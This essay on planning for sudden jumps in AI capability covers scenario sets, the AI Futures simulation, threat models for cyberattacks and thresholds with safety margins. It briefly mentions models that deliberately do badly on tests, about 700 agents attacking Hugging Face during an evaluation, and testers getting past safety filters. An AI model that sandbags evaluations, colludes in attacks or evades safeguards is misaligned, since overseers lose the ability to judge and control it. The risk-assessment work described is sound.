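*AI 2027* drew on trends, war games and expert feedback. Its team wrote the story up to its ending, scrapped it and rewrote it, and later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. Writing a scenario as a story forces authors to explain who does what next, which can reveal gaps that a list of dimensions would hide. It also produces claims that people can check. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than in the story.

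However, vivid stories seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to be entirely right. If a story has 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely it was that such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen. The second group gave a higher probability, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

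The date in a title can mislead readers too. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later.

#### Sets of scenarios

Presenting several scenarios together makes readers less likely to mistake any one of them for a prediction. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' finished set, which ranges from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid take-off. The think tank also estimated yearly gains on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, assuming about 0.05 to 0.1 in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. Planners could watch for such gains as early signs, although the think tank calls the figures illustrative.

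The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do by 2030. If progress stalls, AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. If progress slows, AI can do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. In the variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", AI's abilities are uneven.

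The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives possible causes for each of these scenarios. For example, progress might stall because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, developers can't get enough compute, or investment falls sharply. Planners can watch for these causes before a slowdown shows up in the models' scores.

Scenarios can go out of date quickly. The OECD used information up to October 2025, and in its first scenario AI stays at about its level at that time. Advances in 2026, including solutions to famous mathematical problems, have already ruled this out, though progress could still stall at a higher level. By June, even the British government's lowest capability score for 2030 meant AI substantially stronger than today's.

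Earlier versions also show how much the choice of scenarios depends on judgement. For the original British set in 2023, officials combined the extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 scenarios. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The updated set leaves out any action the British government might take, so that officials can test policies against the scenarios.

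None of these three sets has a separate dimension for how suddenly AI progresses. The Centre for Future Generations considered a take-off in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its nine dimensions, reasoning that the main effect would be a higher chance of misaligned AI. The British authors do warn that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough, and they suggest testing plans against unexpected shocks. A planner could add a sudden capability jump to every scenario, including the slow ones, and check whether the plan still works.

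### A toy simulation of jumps

A small simulation with invented numbers can show how much jumps might matter. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score 14 points above the current best, and the best score rises steadily by 14 points a year. On this trend alone, the best model reaches the threshold in 12 months. Now suppose there are also 7-point jumps that arrive at random, once every two years on average.

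A program simulates the score month by month. Each month it adds 1.17 points for the trend and, with a probability of about 4%, another 7 points for a jump. It records the month in which the total reaches the threshold of 14 points, then starts again. About 2,200 of 10,000 runs would reach the threshold within six months.

This model is simple enough to check with a formula. After six months, the trend has added 7 points, so one jump is enough to reach the threshold. If jumps arrive independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

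1 − e^(−rt) = 1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22%

In the last column of the table, the jumps vary in size but still average 7 points. Their sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small jumps are common and large ones are rare.

| Time from now | Trend alone | Every jump is 7 points | Jumps average 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 6 months | 0% | 22% | 9% |
| 9 months | 0% | 31% | 21% |
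| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Critics often object that simulations only return their authors' assumptions, and this one is very sensitive to them. If every jump were 6 points instead of 7, a single jump would leave the score one point short after six months, and the chance of reaching the threshold by then would fall from 22% to less than 3%. How often jumps occur matters less. The chance would be 12% with one jump every four years and 39% with one a year.

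Analysts also have to decide whether the measured trend already includes past jumps. In this example, jumps add 3.5 points a year on average. If the measured trend of 14 points a year includes them, steady progress adds only 10.5, and one jump again falls short after six months.

Nobody has enough data on past jumps to choose between these versions with confidence. The simulation is still useful because it shows what analysts would need to find out, starting with the size of past jumps. Every version also includes some chance of reaching the threshold early, which a forecast from the trend alone would leave out.

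### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, maintains a much larger simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the version from December 2025. Its inputs include the expected growth in compute and research staff, the trend in METR's time horizon, and estimates of how much AI helps researchers. The simulation then repeats four steps:

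1. It multiplies the available training compute by software efficiency, which is how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute.
2. From the result, it estimates how much coding AI can do and how good AI is at choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. It combines the work of AI and people with the compute available for experiments to estimate research output.
4. It raises software efficiency according to that output and returns to the first step.

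The simulation mainly estimates when AI would reach certain milestones. An "Automated Coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff, and a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would make all the company's human researchers obsolete. The simulation also estimates when superintelligence would follow. Each date is a range because the simulation runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

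METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows why such a loop can accelerate. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so each of the last few percentage points adds far more speed than an early one. Research as a whole speeds up less, because it also needs compute for experiments.

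#### Guesses among the inputs

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Changes to the model's design also moved its authors' median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence did.

METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in its own simpler model. One of the 33 controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Changing it could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When METR varied the parameters of its own model, the date depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much automation a given improvement brings.

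Analysts usually test a simulation by checking whether it would have predicted the past. METR thinks this is probably impossible for its own model, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

A single impressive release can change forecasters' guesses. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because of Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, this change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

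#### The August change of anchors

An anchor is the measurement the model uses to estimate how far away the Automated Coder is. The first anchor was METR's time horizon. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagree about how the trend will continue.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more anchors. One is the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They illustrate it with a simple model in which uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

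months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the milestone would fall in May 2029 if the present uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

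Staff surveys may also exaggerate the effect of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. These figures cover research as a whole, not just coding, but they show how much estimates can depend on the question asked.

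The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each anchor. The three authors' overall forecasts were also quite different, with median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

#### Keeping only the runs that fit

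In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was faster than in most of the simulated futures. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they had inferred from METR's figures. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these runs was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

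Filtering is a sensible way to bring new evidence into a simulation, but it works poorly when few runs fit the evidence. Very few did here, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, so the new date depends on unusual combinations of inputs. Lifland and colleagues also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They looked for errors in the model too, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

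Tadepalli objects to a more basic assumption in the model, that the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that outperforms top experts in nearly every field is just another milestone. Many people who expect a longer wait think this step will be slow because it requires data from outside AI research. METR's report is about the speed of AI research, so it can't settle that disagreement.

Superhuman AI research ability might soon lead to expert ability in nearly every field, or it might stay narrow for years. Running the simulation more times can't settle which will happen, because every run makes the same assumption about it. Planners can instead give each possibility its own row in a scenario grid, run a separate simulation for each row, and look for plans that work in both.

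## Modelling threats that do not yet exist

To work out what could go wrong with its pumps if AI progresses suddenly, a water company needs a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. A scenario of sudden AI progress doesn't include this detail.

Ordinary threat modelling starts from systems that already exist. A company with computer-controlled pumps would list the computers, the known flaws in their software and the people who might attack them. It might conclude that the risk is low because few attackers have the skill to damage the pumps. In forward-looking threat modelling, the company assumes that AI has gained a capability it now lacks and works out what would follow. If a future model could find a usable flaw in almost any industrial control system, a shortage of skilled attackers would no longer protect the company, but a manual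 shut-off valve still would. The company can learn this without predicting when such a model will appear, or whether one ever will.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review from SaferAI, argues that analysts should combine tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm with estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Public work on AI mostly does one without the other. Developers measure what their models can do, but a capability score is only an input to a risk model because it leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and what might stop them.

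### From hazards to recorded estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues combine both tasks in their version of probabilistic risk assessment, a method nuclear engineers have long used. Engineers can break a plant into pumps, valves and switches and combine the failure rates of the parts. An AI model does not divide into such parts, and its behaviour can change with every new version. Their version therefore starts from what the AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to.

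Assessors begin by listing hazards under those three headings: capabilities such as planning, knowledge such as expertise in biology, and forms of access such as an internet connection. They also list where the harm would fall, such as on public infrastructure or people's health. They then take one entry at a time and imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holding everything else fixed. The procedure deals with jumps by making assessors think about levels of ability that the system has not shown.

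They also consider how an agent could cause harm by succeeding or by failing. A highly competent agent might find a flaw in the pump controls for an attacker, while an incompetent one might misread a sensor and shut off the water. Finally, they look for dangerous combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network, which could plan attacks that would be impossible if it lacked any of the three.

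The next step is to trace paths between an AI capability and a harm in both directions. Working forwards, an assessor might go from advanced reasoning to the discovery of a flaw, then to a disabled water system and a public health emergency. Working backwards, the assessor starts with a city that has had no safe water for a week and asks what went wrong. The answer might be a wrong chemical dose that nobody noticed, which someone thinking only about hackers and pumps could miss.

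Assessors then estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands. Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, the third at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and the highest at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. The top band for likelihood covers chances of at least 1 in 10 over the period of the assessment, the next covers chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and most lower bands continue in steps of ten. To choose a band, assessors can break the path into parts:

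P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Test results can support these estimates. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor could treat that as partial evidence for one step of a path. A standard table then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. This record is especially useful when a jump occurs. Assessors may have given a path a low likelihood because tests suggested that the system lacked a necessary capability. If a new version has that capability, they can use the record to find every estimate that assumed the system lacked it. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment, such as a sudden improvement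 in a model's ability to deceive.

When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems justified. The summary reports the highest risk level instead of an average. This makes the team less likely to underestimate a risk, but a team that examines 200 paths will probably find a higher maximum than one that examines 20, even for the same system. Comparisons between systems are therefore fair only if the assessments were equally thorough. The published workbook for the procedure was an early version in its first user tests, so it has no record of accuracy yet.

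### What classical techniques add

The review by Touzet and colleagues covers the main techniques that safety engineers use to trace and quantify paths to harm. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well each technique would work for a capability that no model has shown.

| Technique | How it works | What it adds | If the capability is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Starts from a harm and works back to its causes, joined by AND and OR | The smallest combinations of failures that would cause the harm | Copes if analysts include the capability as a possible cause |
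| Event tree | Starts from one event and branches wherever a safeguard holds or fails | The order of events and the chance of each outcome | Copes if analysts assume the capability at the start |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Maps who or what controls each part of a system and looks for unsafe decisions | Harms that occur although no part has broken | Copes well, but gives no probabilities |
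| Bayesian network | Connects uncertain events through conditional probabilities | Dependencies between events, and a way to update estimates | Copes with an uncertain capability, but not with a path nobody drew |

A fault tree for the water company might show that an attacker needs a software flaw, the skill to exploit it, and pumps without a manual override. If a future model could supply both the flaw and the skill, a manual override would be the only remaining protection. The company could see this from the tree without estimating any probabilities.

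An event tree can start from a hypothetical event. An example from Touzet and colleagues begins with the release of a model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether it reaches critical infrastructure.

System-theoretic analysis depends least on knowing which capability will arrive. In the review's example, an automated checker approves a disguised request for laboratory instructions while a human override is delayed. The same analysis could reveal that a company releases models before their tests are complete, which is unsafe whether the next jump is in biology or hacking. The company would still need estimates of likelihood and harm to decide how much to spend on fixing the problem.

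Bayesian networks are useful when several uncertain factors interact. The risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack, for instance, depends on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. Analysts can start with a rough probability for the capability and revise it as test results arrive. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to set cybersecurity risk thresholds and catalogues benchmarks for assessing AI models.

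Failure mode and effects analysis, another standard technique, is less suitable. Analysts using it go through the parts of a process and consider how each could fail, so they can easily overlook a capability that is not yet part of any process.

### A mapped path for cyberattacks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps paths for six kinds of risk. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequences could include damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or international conflict. Chin treats the skills as a hazard rather than a harm in themselves because defenders can use them too.

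Developers can limit a model's offensive skills before an attack, and potential victims can strengthen their defences and prepare to limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Measures that take effect later depend less on knowing what the model can do. For example, a water company can use a manual shut-off valve whether the attacker is a person, a model or both.

Chin compares this path with Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. Modern AI probably played no part in that attack. The case therefore supports the later steps of the path, from a compromised control system to physical damage, and modellers have to assume only the AI's contribution.

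### An event tree before and after a jump

An event tree with invented numbers shows how a jump could change the water company's risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some model can find flaws in control systems like the company's. If one can, there is a 10% chance that a hostile group obtains it. The group would make ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing harm. The expected number of harmful attacks a year is

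0.3 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.003

Then a new model performs far better at such tasks. The chance that the capability exists rises to 90%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises to 10%:

0.9 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.09

This is thirty times as many. The capability's existence accounts for a factor of three, and the higher success rate for a factor of ten.

| Branch | Before | After | Possible defence | Does it still hold? |
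|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model has the capability | 0.3 | 0.9 | Limit the skill during development | Too late for this model |
| Attackers obtain it | 0.1 | 0.1 | Check users and protect the model from theft | Yes, unless the model leaks or becomes freely available |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10 | Detect and block abusive accounts | Yes, unless automation makes attempts much cheaper |
| Success per attempt | 0.01 | 0.1 | Repair known flaws and detect familiar attacks | Only partly, as the model finds new flaws |

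Halving attackers' access would halve the expected number of attacks both before and after the jump. That would prevent 0.0015 attacks a year before the jump and 0.045 after it, so the same defence becomes thirty times as valuable. A manual override does not appear in the tree because it would limit the damage from a successful attack, however the attacker got in.

The two unchanged branches are also the easiest to get wrong. If anyone could download the model, the group's chance of obtaining it might be close to 1, and the expected number of attacks would be about 0.9 a year. If the group also automated its work and made 50 attempts, the expected number would rise to 4.5. Analysts who change only the capability branches could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a jump.

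The chance of at least one harmful attack in a year rises from about 0.29% to 5.9%. This is a smaller increase than in the expected number of attacks, because successful attacks would come in clusters. Most years would have none, but a year in which the group had the model could have several. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, the twentyfold rise in the chance of an attack moves the risk up by only one likelihood band. Broad bands suit uncertain estimates, but they can hide a large increase in risk.

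Even an unlikely jump can matter to the company. If the chance of a jump is above about 3%, it accounts for more than half of the expected attacks, and at 20% it accounts for 88%. A threat model based only on present systems would leave out most of the risk.

### Newer models and their numbers

Researchers have begun to build such models with real data, though many of the inputs are still estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each attacker makes a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimated the risk with little or no AI, then how it would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score.

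This lets them estimate the risk from AI that does not exist yet. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and considered both the best scores at the time and "saturation", the point at which AI can reliably do every task. The best AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine risk models, and saturation increased it significantly further. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the risk models. If a jump in capability doubled all four factors, expected damage would rise sixteenfold.

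Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for one of the risk models over two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, and these predicted less total risk than the human experts did, with the largest differences on the hardest tasks. The estimates were therefore least certain for the most capable AI models, which matter most for anticipating a jump.

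The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their estimates also stop at benchmark saturation, and the best score on Cybench had already reached 82% by the end of 2025. Estimates for stronger models will need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert judgements.

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues proposed a simpler model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They put the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that cost by 1%, the extra cost would be $5 billion a year, or $1 billion to $10 billion across the interval.

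The estimated cost depends heavily on the baseline. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a thirtieth of the worldwide estimate. An analyst who used only reported losses would put the extra cost of the same 1% increase at $166 million. The worldwide estimate includes spending on defence, not all of which is harm from attacks, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

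They also include how a developer releases a model. A public service that runs the model on the developer's computers has an exposure of 1. Restricted access gets a lower value, while a model that anyone can download may get a higher one, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

In this model, the effect of a jump depends on where in an attack it occurs. If every step has to succeed, an AI model that made a step certain when it had worked half the time would only double the attack's chance of success. But when attackers have alternatives, one improvement may be enough to make success likely. If they can get into a network through phishing, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time, their overall chance is 28%. Raising the success rate for the software flaw to 60% would raise their overall chance to 68%, even if their phishing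 got no better.

Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes, success rates and release values as illustrative. They applied the same structure to biological weapons but found too little evidence to produce a usable number. Researchers can therefore use a well-specified formula to identify what they need to measure long before they can trust its answer.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

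Uplift is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI beyond what existing tools provide. Researchers can measure it by giving some people AI and others only ordinary tools such as web search, but these studies take months, and developers may release several models in that time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores instead.

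They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that people did twice as well with it. Researchers would use past studies to fit a regression, a formula that gives each benchmark score a weight:

predicted U = b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

Biology exams might predict uplift in biology, and programming and hacking tests might predict uplift in cyberattacks. A developer could then put each new model's scores into the formula, run a full human study when the predicted uplift passed a preset level, and do occasional spot checks otherwise.

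This would be much faster than repeating every study, but there are few results to learn from. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, but four have no usable ratio and are recorded only as showing no significant effect. The ratios from the other five varied widely. In a study by Anthropic, people given a virus-reconstruction task did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.32 times as well with Claude Sonnet 3.7, though the list gives no design or sample size for it. The ratio was 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people researching biological threats and 0.94 in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks, and neither difference was statistically significant.

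The same model can get different results in different studies. Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratio for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons was 2.1 in a study published alongside the model and 1.5 in a later study of the same kind of task. A regression fitted to so few and such inconsistent results could not reliably separate the effects of several benchmarks.

The formula is also weakest for the most worrying kind of jump, when AI enables people to do a task they cannot do at all without it. The ratio then has a denominator of zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as infinite uplift and a reason for the highest scrutiny, but no weighted sum of benchmark scores can predict an infinite value. A forecaster would need a separate model to predict whether people become able to do the task.

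A formula that relied heavily on a virology troubleshooting test would have overestimated how much AI would help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. A model had already matched expert virologists on that test, yet AI gave novices no clear advantage in the trial.

Researchers also cannot ethically test the most harmful tasks directly, so they have to use safer substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the task of concern. That threshold is low, since a substitute that just meets it explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the task of concern.

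### Objections and replies

Any threat model can miss a path to harm that nobody imagined. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that AI models learn from different data than people do, and in different ways. A language model that also trained on genetic data, for instance, might identify a biological threat that no human expert had considered.

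The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a threat model can include a danger in general but miss the form it takes. Chin had allowed for cyberattacks by AI without human involvement, but described them as intentional misuse by a single agent. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents worked together during an evaluation. Chin does say that the mapped paths are only examples.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their procedure cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns. They argue that a systematic search should still find more dangers than a short list of familiar ones would, and that working backwards from harms makes the search less dependent on guessing what AI will do. This argument is fair, and it is also a reason to prefer defences close to the harm. For example, a manual override can stop an unmapped attack that a filter for known hacking requests may miss.

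Another objection is that the test results used in these threat models can prove that an AI model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt at each, and all of them with repeated attempts. An analyst who had put 5% into the last branch of an event tree would have underestimated the expected number of attacks by a factor of about 14.

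Analysts can allow for this by estimating how likely a test is to find an ability that exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test would detect the ability 60% of the time, with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 15%. If the test would detect the ability only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%. A Bayesian network can make this adjustment automatically, but someone still has to estimate the test's detection rate.

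Testers can improve their chances by using methods that attackers lack, such as retraining the model or removing its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this could work for misuse of existing models if testers are better than attackers at bringing out abilities. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it. It also helps less if the model deliberately does badly on tests.

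Even good tests of present models may give no warning about the next one. Many safety policies rely on a milder ability appearing before a dangerous one, but Barnett and Thiergart see little evidence for a dependable gap. A single improvement, such as a better way of using tools, could produce both at once. Forward-looking threat modelling partly addresses this problem because defenders can prepare for the dangerous ability without waiting for the milder one, but it cannot predict how long they have.

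The probabilities are the hardest part to defend. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, five were still above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but few of the experts may have considered what their answers implied together. A loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, though it is only a fifth of the yearly cost of cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use. The estimates may therefore mix bad years for existing problems with events that have never happened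 before.

Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to trust figures that look precise, and they do not claim that numbers are more accurate than words. They recommend formal methods of questioning experts, training in estimating probabilities, and clear statements of confidence. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand.

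Wisakanto and colleagues defend rough estimates by arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one. How rough an estimate can be depends on the decision. Suppose a successful attack would cost the water company $100 million, and an override that prevented the damage would cost $1 million a year. The override is worth buying if the company expects more than 0.01 successful attacks a year. The invented event tree gave 0.09 after a jump, so the override would still be worth buying if that estimate were nearly nine times too high. Before the jump it gave 0.003, so the company would wrongly decide against the override if that estimate were too low by a little more than a factor of three.

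## Setting thresholds and margins before a jump

Strong safeguards restrict or delay an AI developer's product, so the developer has to decide how capable a model must be to justify them. If it waits for a surprising test result, it will make that decision under pressure from customers and rivals.

A rule agreed in advance has four parts. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. The warning level is lower, and staff start preparing the safeguards when a model reaches it. A testing schedule sets how often staff check for either level, and a prepared response sets out what they do at each. Threat models help staff set the threshold, and forecasts help them decide how far below it to set the warning level.

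### Choosing a tripwire

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, calls such thresholds tripwires. They belong to if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or development if it does not. Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a tripwire:

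1. A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm.
2. Cutting the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second criterion excludes risks that developers can easily fix now. For the third, Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion, after allowing for how society would respond. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably spend more on detection after the first incidents. Karnofsky suggested six capabilities, including guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a biological weapon, finding valuable software flaws much faster, and automating AI research.

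The decisive test in the fourth criterion is a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run. Any model that could pass the limit eval would also pass these, so a failure on one of them is reassuring. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could show that it is safe, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model may well have the dangerous capability.

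Once models pass cheap tests, those tests are no longer reassuring. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, but also with a stronger one.

The fifth criterion keeps the list short but makes the list depend on forecasts. Someone who chose tripwires using the biosecurity forecasts described earlier could have left out virology troubleshooting, a skill o3 already had.

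### How far below the threshold to warn

The safety margin has to cover the progress that models make while the developer is finding out and responding, plus an allowance for a jump:

margin = growth per year × (months between tests + months to install safeguards) / 12 + jump allowance

Suppose the best score on a test of a dangerous skill rises by 14 points a year. The company tests every two months and needs four months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level on one test, so the company doesn't start installing safeguards until the next test two months later, and finishes four months after that. Scores rise by 7 points in those six months.

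Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. A jump of that size would add about 8 points to the safety margin, bringing it to about 15. If a score of 100 is dangerous, the warning level should be 85.

| Growth per year | Jump allowance | Rise during the delay | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | None | 7 | 7 |
| 14 points | 8 points (7 months of trend) | 7 | 15 |
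| 28 points | 8 points, as before | 14 | 22 |
| 28 points | 16 points (7 months of the faster trend) | 14 | 30 |
| 14 points | 15 points (13 months of trend) | 7 | 22 |

If growth doubled and the company left its warning level at 85, its margin would be 7 points too small. At the faster pace, capability grows 7 points in three months, so a dangerous model could exist without safeguards for that long. The fourth row applies if jumps grow along with the trend, and nobody knows whether they do. The last row uses 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, and shows that uncertainty about the size of one past jump matters as much here as doubling the pace.

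The company could also shorten the delay. Testing every month instead of every two months would save only about 1 point. Building the safeguards in advance, so that installing them took one month instead of four, would save 3.5 points, or 7 if growth had doubled.

Safeguards that nobody has built yet may take longer than four months. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, more than seven months after setting the goal and almost three months ahead of its target. A company that started such work only at the warning level would need a margin of about 11 points, plus an allowance for any jump.

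The formula leaves out at least two things. The first is that tests can understate what a model can do with better tools or more compute, which calls for a further allowance. The second is which score is dangerous. A general index such as the ECI can't determine that, so the company needs a test tied to a particular threat model.

### Warning levels in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development as well for one at Critical. Reaching High is therefore also a warning that Critical may be next. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach when it published a companion document on legal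 requirements in California and the European Union.

A warning is of little use without a planned response. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet decided what to do about Critical capabilities. The question became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because it triggers action before anyone has proved that the danger exists, but a few days is far too short to design safeguards from scratch.

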